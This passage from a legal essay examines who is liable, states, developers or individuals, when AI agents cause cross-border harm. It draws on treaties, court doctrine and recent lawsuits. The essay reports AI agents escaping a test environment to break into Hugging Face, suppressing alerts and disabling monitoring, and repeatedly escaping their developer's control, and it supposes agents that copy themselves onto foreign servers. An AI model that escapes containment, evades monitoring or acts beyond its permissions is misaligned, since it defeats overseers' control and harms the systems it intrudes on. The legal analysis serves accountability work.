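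Those other countries can offer access to their markets. They could agree to let a foreign developer sell agents to their hospitals and ministries only if its home state accepts capped liability or the developer pays into their fund. The first option would give a home state's companies a reason to lobby for the treaty. The agreement would still leave out a company that sells nothing abroad but whose agent gets into a foreign network.

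## Sixth view: companies and individuals should answer, not states

Most proposals for state liability end with the state trying to get its money back from the developer. The sixth view holds that the injured government should claim from the developer directly, without involving the home state.

The developer chose the training data, the rewards and the limits on the agent's permissions. It holds the logs that show what went wrong, and nobody else can retrain the model or repair the test environment. California relies on similar reasoning in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The office of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California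 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

State liability also raises Tran's worry that taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the profits. It could even shield the company, which could refer every victim to the foreign ministry.

The Nuremberg tribunal argued in 1946 that people, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes, and that the law has to punish those people. A company is also an abstract entity, so this argument places responsibility on its executives.

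### Fines and audits

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, but the offence can be as simple as withholding documents or refusing evaluators access to a model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

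In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had been filing incident reports, as the Act requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That weakens the claim that developers have the knowledge, although they are still best placed to find out.

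The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an agent that escapes from an internal test. Its prohibitions are more straightforward. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. With this ban, legislators have imposed a duty on companies without a treaty between states.

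In the United States, the newest rules come from individual states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a statute that covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law counts property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, a threshold 1,000 times the maximum penalty for a first violation.

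California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, is milder. A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. But the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant to the case but not conclusive. This is a sensible compromise, since developers have some reason to get audited but an audit doesn't guarantee them immunity.

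The auditors' independence is a weak point. Under SB 813, an auditor may take money from the company it is assessing, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A separate California bill, AB 1405, would create a register of auditors and, according to CalMatters, stop them from accepting a job with a company during its audit.

Fines and audits may prevent another incident, but a foreign government that has already been harmed needs a claim for damages to get compensation.

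### What English law leaves open

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how claims for harm caused by AI would work in English courts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published it in July 2026. It isn't binding, but judges will probably consider it because few AI cases have reached the courts.

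The taskforce starts from a domestic version of the non-transfer principle. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that because an AI system has no legal personality, the law must allocate responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. If the parties have no contract, the main route to liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

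Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a criminal misuses the system, the developer would be liable only if the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. For a general-purpose system, the circumstances would have to be even more extreme. Freshfields mentions the taskforce's analogy of a knife manufacturer, who isn't generally liable for a stabbing. A developer may therefore be more likely to be liable when its agent breaks into a ministry unprompted than when a customer orders the break-in, which is roughly the reverse of what the responsibility gap would suggest.

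Much depends on what counts as an act "of the kind in question". Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that if agents have already broken into a software company, it is foreseeable that one will open a government's files. They say deployers ought to know about this kind of harm from published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, and that foreseeability doesn't require anyone to predict exactly how the harm will happen. They count an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk, so it can't serve as a defence. This is persuasive for an agent released after the summer of 2026, but less so for one released two years earlier.

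The taskforce also leaves open how developers and deployers would share the loss. A&O Shearman calls firms that build products on someone else's model the "squeezed middle", because they may owe damages to those they harm but be unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

A victim can't avoid these questions by treating the agent as an employee. An employer's liability for an employee depends on a person having committed a wrong, which an AI system can't do. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a partial way around this for "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The hospital is likely to be liable if an AI tool harms a patient, even if using the tool was reasonable. But a developer doesn't normally owe a foreign ministry a comparable duty.

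Under English law, the victim may get nothing if everyone was careful and there is no relevant contract, because strict liability for defective products doesn't cover pure software. The victim may also be unable to prove causation when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that this gap is more theoretical than real, because judges have found ways to compensate workers with asbestos cancer who couldn't prove which exposure caused it. He is probably right about the judges' ingenuity, but those workers had suffered an injury that the law recognises, whereas English negligence law is reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce excluded data protection, which is one of the more natural bases for a complaint about opened files.

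### Nuclear operators as a treaty model

States have already written treaties that make companies pay for cross-border disasters. The two main ones, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, cover accidents at civilian nuclear plants.

The operator of a nuclear plant pays for the damage from an accident whether or not anyone was careless, with a few exceptions such as war. Only the operator is liable, so victims can't sue the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty pump. Lawyers call this channelling. It spares victims from having to find out whose mistake caused the accident, and it lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy instead of spreading it over every supplier. Suppliers also pressed for channelling because they feared ruinous lawsuits abroad.

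The treaties let states cap what the operator owes in exchange for strict liability. The operator must hold insurance or other security, and under the Vienna Convention the state where the plant is located must cover any shortfall up to the cap. Most of the Paris Convention's members add further layers of public money, the scheme Tran describes. Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which must treat foreign victims like its own citizens, and courts in the other member states must recognise the judgments.

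The Vienna Convention defines the operator as whoever the state has designated or recognised as such, so everybody knows who is liable before anything goes wrong. An AI treaty could usefully copy this. A register of liable companies would at least give the injured government the names of the company and its insurer, which the non-transfer principle doesn't.

Copying the nuclear rule literally would make the wrong company liable, though. The "operator" of an AI agent is often a customer, perhaps a small accountancy firm, and the developer is in the position of the reactor's designer. Channelling would make the accountants pay for a flaw they couldn't have found and protect the company that trained the model. It would make more sense to channel liability to the developer and let it recover the money from a customer who caused the damage deliberately, much as nuclear operators can from saboteurs.

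Insurance may be the harder part to copy. Blycha and colleagues warn that the scale of the risk could deter people from using agents at all if legislators impose strict liability before companies have a practical way to manage and insure that risk.

### The moral crumple zone

People who apply the sixth view can also hold the wrong individual responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

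One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had relied on the panel.

In a less clear-cut case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but had not correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had done something wrong, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a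 machine she rarely had to correct, and people are bad at such jobs.

The equivalent at an AI developer would be a junior engineer who approved an agent's permissions, or a contractor watching a screen of alerts. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites an OpenAI disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Blaming the contractor for missing an alert that an agent had suppressed would be absurd, but a company that did so could claim to respect the non-transfer principle, since a human would be responsible.

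The best safeguard is to make the company liable first, so that it gains little by blaming its staff. Individuals should be personally liable only if they had the information, authority and time to stop what happened. Courts also need to look further back than the last person who handled the system. For this purpose, Mukherjee and Chang propose a causal graph that maps how developers, deployers, users and the AI systems themselves contributed to the harm. A judge using one might find that a manager who made one engineer responsible for every approval contributed more to the harm than the engineer who clicked "approve".

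Junior staff also need a way to object beforehand. Levi and colleagues explain that the Illinois statute bans retaliation against covered employees who disclose violations and requires an anonymous channel for internal reports. An engineer who warned in writing about the test environment is much harder to blame for it.

Florida's attorney general announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the state was suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deception about ChatGPT's risks. A chief executive has authority that a junior operator lacks, but a court should still ask what he knew and decided.

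### Where company liability runs out

A foreign government can sue a company much as anyone else can. In 1978 the US Supreme Court allowed India and other governments to sue the drug maker Pfizer under American antitrust law. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

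But a government that sues in California has to submit to a foreign judge and may have to give the company's lawyers documents about its own security. If that security was poor, a court may reduce the damages. The government could instead fine the company under its own law, but courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so the fine is only worth something if the company has assets or customers in the government's country. Damages also don't address the complaint that another country's company has intruded on a sovereign state.

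The damage may exceed what the company owns. If an AI agent disabled hospitals in thirty countries, even a large developer could go bankrupt, and its shareholders would lose no more than their shares. Japan had a version of this problem after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The law placed unlimited liability on the plant's owner, TEPCO, but its compulsory cover was only 120 billion yen, and claims ran into the trillions. The government set up a body to finance the payments and took control of the company, so public money had to support payments for which the law made TEPCO alone liable.

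The home state may also protect its developer, for example by granting immunity by statute or classifying the logs that a claimant needs. Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, justified it by arguing that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

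Governments don't always protect AI companies that benefit them economically. California's attorney general sued OpenAI even though, the Los Angeles Times reports, investment in the AI industry, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. But he sued on behalf of Californians. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that his complaint cites the agents' access to non-public data on Australian government websites, but Australia isn't a claimant.

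Some red-line crossings, such as a model copying itself onto a foreign server and then doing nothing, may leave nobody with a loss to sue over. Public authorities can sue in some of these cases because they don't always have to prove an individual's loss. California has accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem at every major AI lab. No court has ruled on the case yet.

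The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 such events as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court order would matter far more. When a government itself crosses a red line, for instance by handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, suing the supplier doesn't hold the government responsible.

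### A rival to state responsibility?

Under international law, the injured government can pursue both the company and the state, provided it doesn't recover the same loss twice. Under the Rome Statute, individual criminal responsibility doesn't affect the responsibility of states. A government normally has to go through the other country's courts first when it takes up a citizen's claim, but not when it complains of a direct injury to itself.

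Holding states responsible conflicts with holding companies and individuals responsible mainly when the rules are badly designed, for instance if the state pays every claim and never recovers the money. A government can also use the possibility of a private lawsuit to deflect a complaint about its own conduct, even if the lawsuit is unlikely to succeed.

Otherwise, company liability completes state accountability and depends on it. The developer should normally pay first, for the reasons supporters of company liability give. But it will pay only if a state keeps its courts open to foreigners, requires insurance and employs inspectors who find out what happened. These are largely the measures due diligence would require. If a legislature grants developers immunity, that is an official decision, so the home state can no longer claim that everything was the company's doing.

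Even if it sued the company, the injured government would still need to show that this decision broke a primary rule. If a home state shields its developer and owes no duty to prevent or repair the harm, the injured government may have no effective claim against the state or the developer.

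## Does any AI red line bind states today?

An investigation can show who built a model and what it did, but a claim against the developer's home state also needs a rule that the state has broken, or one that makes it pay. Chesterman (2021) described this problem in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, before AI agents could do much damage. He started from the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas. The ICJ's predecessor let Turkey prosecute an officer of the French ship because France could not show a rule against it. International law generally leaves states free to act unless they have consented to a prohibition, by treaty or through custom.

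Chesterman concluded that without a treaty, a state owes its neighbours due diligence in trying to prevent harm threatened by an AI system on its territory, and a warning if the harm happens anyway. He wanted states to add a few red lines for activities that violate fundamental norms or seriously endanger other countries, enforced by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought comprehensive global regulation of AI was unrealistic and probably undesirable.

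Five years later, many AI red lines exist on paper. Those usually cited include a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists and two White House announcements from September 2026.

| Candidate | Who is bound | To do what | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Nobody | Governments are asked to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | None |
| Scientists' statement from Beijing, 2024 | Nobody | Limit AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, among other things | None |
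| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Not to sell or use certain systems | Binding inside the EU, with fines |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on parties once in force |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise | Set up controls and audits | Voluntary |
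| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Exchange views and open a channel for incidents | Political commitment |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a working set of red lines. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring, seriously harmful manipulation and the scraping of internet photos to build face databases, among other practices. But the Act is EU law rather than a treaty, so governments outside the EU can't hold member states to it as treaty partners. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. None of its prohibitions covers models that copy themselves or break into computers. For those dangers, the Act only requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

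The Council of Europe convention would at least bind states to one another, though parties may leave out national security and choose mild measures for private companies. Its closest provision to a red line, a paragraph of Article 16, requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban on self-copying models and deciding against it.

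The Global Call's supporters include fifteen winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, but even its complete success would not immediately give an injured government a legal claim. The call's French text, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, asks for a *political* agreement. The organisers hoped that, by the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a ministerial statement would launch them. No report of either had appeared by early December. The organisers also decline to endorse any specific red line, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

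The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West, were more specific. Their Beijing statement defines a copy as either an exact duplicate or a new system of similar or greater ability. This definition has no legal force, but it's useful for anyone drafting a treaty.

The more recent *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, from The Future Society, summarises a closed session of the Athens Roundtable held in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed seven kinds of unacceptable risk. They did not reach full consensus on specific lines, and they identified several obstacles to setting them. Developers already use AI systems to improve AI systems, so any threshold for self-improvement looks arbitrary. Governments and companies may plead national security and claim that superficial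 human oversight is enough. Participants also thought a universal line on loss of control would require the United States and China to coordinate first.

### A promise not to hack

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI), the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made one promise that bears directly on the portal incident. Each company is to have controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The words "in unintended ways" mean that the promise does not cover a break-in that the company or its customer wanted.

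Under the other promises, each company is to check those controls through an internal testing team, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so a company can largely choose its own of each. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as not legally enforceable, although the signatories left open the possibility of making it law. Trump, who also signed, called it "morally binding".

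Trump's signature on the accord probably does not bind the United States. A government's public promise sometimes does bind the state. In 1974, in cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the ICJ held that France was bound by its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and France's statements were about its own conduct. The accord contains voluntary commitments about what six companies will do.

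The accord is more useful as evidence, because Trump's government signed it and could hardly claim later that it did not know AI models can hack.

### Washington and Beijing

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither country promised to prohibit anything. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

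In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident warnings resemble those Chesterman thought states owe their neighbours, but the two countries have agreed to warn only each other, so a third country gets no warning through this channel when an American or Chinese agent enters its servers.

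According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

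Oral agreements can bind states. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that the Norwegian foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the Danes could show what the minister had said, and in what capacity. Here one side's Treasury secretary has summarised a private conversation on television, and nobody has defined a "major" action. Even if the understanding is binding, it concerns armies and wouldn't cover a company's agent.

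### Calls for rules in late 2026

Officials spent the rest of the year asking for common rules, which suggests they didn't think they had them. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November the UN and Barbados ended a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown by calling for a global framework for managing AI risks, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* stressed that the call was a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

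The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked at the summit whether an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She said yes, notably naming the lab rather than its government.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states must not let AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This is more or less the non-transfer principle, though he was talking mainly about war. In the same speech he said that states still had to agree on, among other things, common baselines for the most capable AI systems.

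Two European leaders also made proposals. President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and that market access should depend on accepting its principles (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Around the start of December, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. His guardrails include human control of AI and quick reporting of incidents (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

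Repeated statements like these can eventually help form customary international law. But a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it, and the United States has been objecting. In February its delegation to the AI summit in India argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In November VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

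### Older rules that might do the job

Existing rules bind states even without an AI treaty, and at least one proposed red line overlaps with such a rule. The Global Call's examples include a ban on AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent anyone from developing biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction. The United States, China and Australia are all parties. But this duty concerns the weapon, so a government that lets a company release a model that can design a pathogen isn't clearly in breach before anyone tries to make one.

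The obvious rule for intrusions is sovereignty, which bars one state from exercising power on another's territory without consent. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies it to remote operations that damage or disable equipment, or that interfere with government functions such as elections. The manual records no agreement on whether it covers operations with lesser effects. Governments are divided too. France treats a state's cyberattack on French systems as a breach of French sovereignty, whereas Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. The United States holds that a remote operation on another country's computers is not unlawful in itself. States also spy on each other constantly, and no general rule of international law forbids it.

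So if an agent merely reads a ministry's files or leaves an idle copy of itself on the ministry's server, the ministry's complaint could be disputed. The ministry would also have to attribute the agent's act to another state, because on the usual view only a state can violate another state's sovereignty.

The rule of non-intervention is more widely accepted but narrower. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that a state breaches it by coercing another state on matters that state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. A government that sent an AI agent to change another country's vote count would be in breach. An agent that opens files while looking for statistics isn't coercing anyone, even if a government runs it.

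Human rights law works best when governments themselves cross a red line. Global Partners' *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance apply existing human rights to AI. This is plausible for a state that watches its own population, since the right to privacy already binds it. The organisation's claim that human rights law also binds companies goes too far. The UN's 2011 guiding principles on business give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, but not a legal obligation, and Chesterman stresses that the international obligations fall on states. Human rights law also leaves out a government's own files, and it offers little when a model copies itself without affecting any person.

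### Three versions of one clause

A rule against AI systems copying themselves without authorisation is a good test case for what a binding rule would look like, because scientists, campaigners and officials all worry about such copying and no older rule deals with it directly.

A drafter first has to define self-replication. The Global Call's example would prohibit systems *capable* of copying themselves without authorisation. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, similarly demands that nobody design AI systems "so that they can self-replicate". Capability is an awkward test because copying files is among the easiest things a computer does, so almost any good agent could copy itself if it had access to its own weights. The Athens participants discussed denying models direct access to the hardware they run on, which is easier to check. Prohibiting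 the act of self-replication is simpler than prohibiting the capability.

The treaty must also specify whose permission counts. If the developer's permission were enough, a company could authorise its model to copy itself onto many other people's servers without their consent. So suppose the treaty defines unauthorised copying as an AI system making a working copy of itself, or a new system of similar ability, on a computer whose operator has not agreed to it.

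| Version | Draft clause | What the injured state must prove | What it need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | "No state party shall run an AI system that makes unauthorised copies of itself." | The copying, and that the people who ran the system acted for the state | Damage, intent or carelessness |
| Prevention | "Each state party shall take all appropriate measures, including mandatory testing and a means of immediate shutdown, to prevent unauthorised copying by AI systems that persons under its jurisdiction develop or run." | The copying, the link to a person under the state's jurisdiction, and a measure the state failed to take | That anyone acted for the state |
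| Compensation | "Each state party shall pay for damage in another state party from unauthorised copying by an AI system whose developer is based in its territory, whether or not anyone was at fault. Damage includes the reasonable cost of finding and removing copies." | The damage, its cause, and where the developer is based | A breach, fault or attribution |

Suppose a company in Norway is testing an agent, and the agent copies itself onto a public hospital's servers in Chile. The copy does nothing, but Chile spends $200,000 finding and deleting it.

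Under the ban, Chile has a claim only if Norwegian officials ran or controlled the test. If the Norwegian health ministry had run the agent, Chile would win without showing that the copy did any harm.

Chile can succeed under the prevention clause even though the company is private. The clause names testing and shutdown, so if Norway never required a test, Chile doesn't have to argue about what else a careful government would have done. But to recover the $200,000, it must also show that a test would have caught the fault. The clause is also weak before any accident, because the ICJ held in *Bosnian Genocide* that a state breaches a duty to prevent something only if that thing happens. Norway could fail to supervise its developers for years without breaching the duty to prevent copying, as long as no model copied itself. Drafters could avoid this by putting the testing requirement in a separate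 sentence, so that a government breaches it as soon as it fails to require a test.

Under the compensation clause, Chile gets its $200,000 once it shows the bill and identifies the model. But Norway has done nothing unlawful, so Chile can't demand that Norway change its laws. A rich government might treat such payments as a cost of having an AI industry. If the hospital's own staff had deleted the copy in five minutes, Chile would have almost nothing to claim.

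Chile would benefit most from having both prevention and compensation. States are more likely to sign up to prevention than to compensation, since they accepted something similar for biological weapons. But the United States would not accept the word "must" in a comparable paragraph about autonomous weapons, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

The article could also include the non-transfer principle: "Responsibility and accountability under this article cannot be transferred to an AI system." This would help most with the ban. If the health ministry had run the agent, Norway couldn't argue that the agent had decided to copy itself and that the copying was therefore nobody's act. Attributing the agent's acts directly to the state, as some lawyers propose for weapons, would achieve this more plainly. The principle would add little to the prevention clause, which already makes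 the duty Norway's, and nothing to the compensation clause, where fault is irrelevant. It wouldn't make Norway answer for the company's conduct under any of the three clauses, because it covers only transfers of responsibility to AI systems, not to companies.

In 2021, Chesterman proposed a more useful rule as a possible global red line, requiring that the conduct of AI systems remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. Chile would need to trace the system under any of the three clauses, since it can't bring a claim until it knows whose model was on the hospital's servers. A traceability requirement also gives governments a duty they can breach, which the non-transfer principle alone does not.

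## Can unforeseen machine behaviour excuse a state?

Suppose a trade ministry runs an AI agent to collect published customs figures, and the agent gets into the server of a foreign embassy in the same city and opens its files. The ministry is part of the state, so attributing the agent's actions to the state is straightforward. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are, and lawyers generally take that to include electronic files. The government apologises but denies responsibility, arguing that no official wanted or foresaw the intrusion.

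### Does anyone have to be at fault?

Officials' intentions usually make no difference, because under the ILC Articles any requirement of fault depends on the primary rule, the obligation the state is accused of breaking. The commentary on the Articles does not presume any particular standard, such as intent or carelessness. The rule on embassy archives does not mention state of mind, so the ministry probably broke it when the agent opened the files.

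The rule against genocide, by contrast, requires intent. If an army's targeting software picks out mostly members of one ethnic group because of a quirk in its training data, the killings may well violate IHL, but they are not genocide unless people acting for the state had that intent.

Other rules depend on knowledge. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state can be responsible for helping another state break the law, but Zigane explains that the helper must know the circumstances that make the other state's conduct wrongful. A government that supplies targeting software without knowing that the software mistakes farmers for fighters would not be responsible under this article for the first mistaken strike. Once the UN had published a report on the strikes, the government would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know.

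Proving that the ministry ran the agent therefore doesn't settle how strict the ministry's obligation was. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two. In 2002 a committee reviewing an investment award in a dispute with Argentina criticised the arbitrators for writing about "a strict liability of attribution", since attribution has nothing to do with the standard of liability.

### Force majeure

If a machine's misbehaviour causes a state to break a rule unintentionally, the most fitting excuse the state can plead is force majeure, under Article 23. It applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it "materially impossible" to perform an obligation. The typical case is a military aircraft that a storm blows into another country's airspace. A state can't use this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk of it. The state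 must also prove force majeure, which is difficult for a government that can't explain why its agent did what it did.

The commentary describes an irresistible force as a constraint that the state could not avoid or oppose by its own means. An agent that exceeds its permissions rarely fits this description, because the ministry can cancel its password, block its network access or switch it off. Even if officials don't notice the intrusion for hours, that delay doesn't make it irresistible.

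**The event must be unforeseen.** Nobody can have foreseen it, and it must not have been "of an easily foreseeable kind". The word "kind" weakens the ministry's case. Its officials could not have predicted which server the agent would enter, but after the incidents of 2026 they could hardly claim, as a government more plausibly could have in 2023, that nobody could foresee an agent entering *some* server without permission.

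**Beyond the state's control.** Unlike a storm, the agent operated from inside the state, using the ministry's account and password. The Commission's 1980 draft required an unforeseen *external* event, but the final 2001 text omits "external", so a government could argue that a hidden fault in its own software now qualifies as an excuse. That argument is weak, because the fault must still be beyond the state's control, and the ministry chose the software and set its permissions.

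The ministry would have a stronger excuse if outsiders had hijacked its agent. Claims commissions often refused to hold governments responsible for damage by rebels whose attacks nobody could have foreseen, and a sufficiently novel hack is a similar case. An ordinary hack is not comparable, because states can foresee it. In 2019 the CCW parties had already endorsed the principle that states should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or acquire autonomous weapons.

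The requirement of **material impossibility** defeats many pleas. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour. France later agreed to keep two of the officers involved on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but flew one of them home early for medical treatment. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal rejected force majeure as an excuse because the test is absolute impossibility, not added difficulty. The ministry could have respected the embassy's archives by not running the agent, or by giving it access only to the customs website. The expense of closer supervision would not have made it impossible.

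The 1980 draft also excused a state if the event had made it materially impossible "to know that its conduct was not in conformity" with the obligation. That clause fits the case of an AI agent working unwatched overnight. But the 2001 text omits it, so a government that didn't know what its agent was doing has to find its defence in the primary rule.

The 2001 text is more generous than the 1980 draft about the state's own role. The draft denied the excuse to any state that had contributed to the situation, whereas under the final version a contribution rules out the excuse only if the situation is "due" to the state's conduct. According to the commentary, a state can still plead force majeure if it contributed unwittingly and in good faith, by doing something that did not make the event any less unforeseen. A ministry that had tested its agent thoroughly would rely on this passage. But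 the ministry did more than contribute, because it started the agent and gave it the means to get in.

Carelessness rules out the excuse even when the harm is accidental. In 1906 a French warship was holding rifle practice at the Chinese port of Chefoo when the USS *Chattanooga* entered the harbour through the public channel. A bullet mortally wounded an American officer, Lieutenant England. The US government accepted that the shooting was an accident but still obtained reparation, arguing that the French officers in charge should have stopped the firing when the ship came into range of it. A ministry that leaves an AI agent running unsupervised with wide permissions is in much the same position.

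A state can't use an event as an excuse if it has already accepted the risk of that event, but the acceptance must be unequivocal and directed towards the states it owes the obligation to. Using software that everyone knows to be unreliable probably isn't a clear enough acceptance, but a treaty clause could be.

Even if a government met all these conditions, force majeure would excuse it only as long as the impossibility lasted, so the ministry would have to remove the agent as soon as it could. Article 27 of the ILC Articles also leaves open whether the state owes compensation for material loss.

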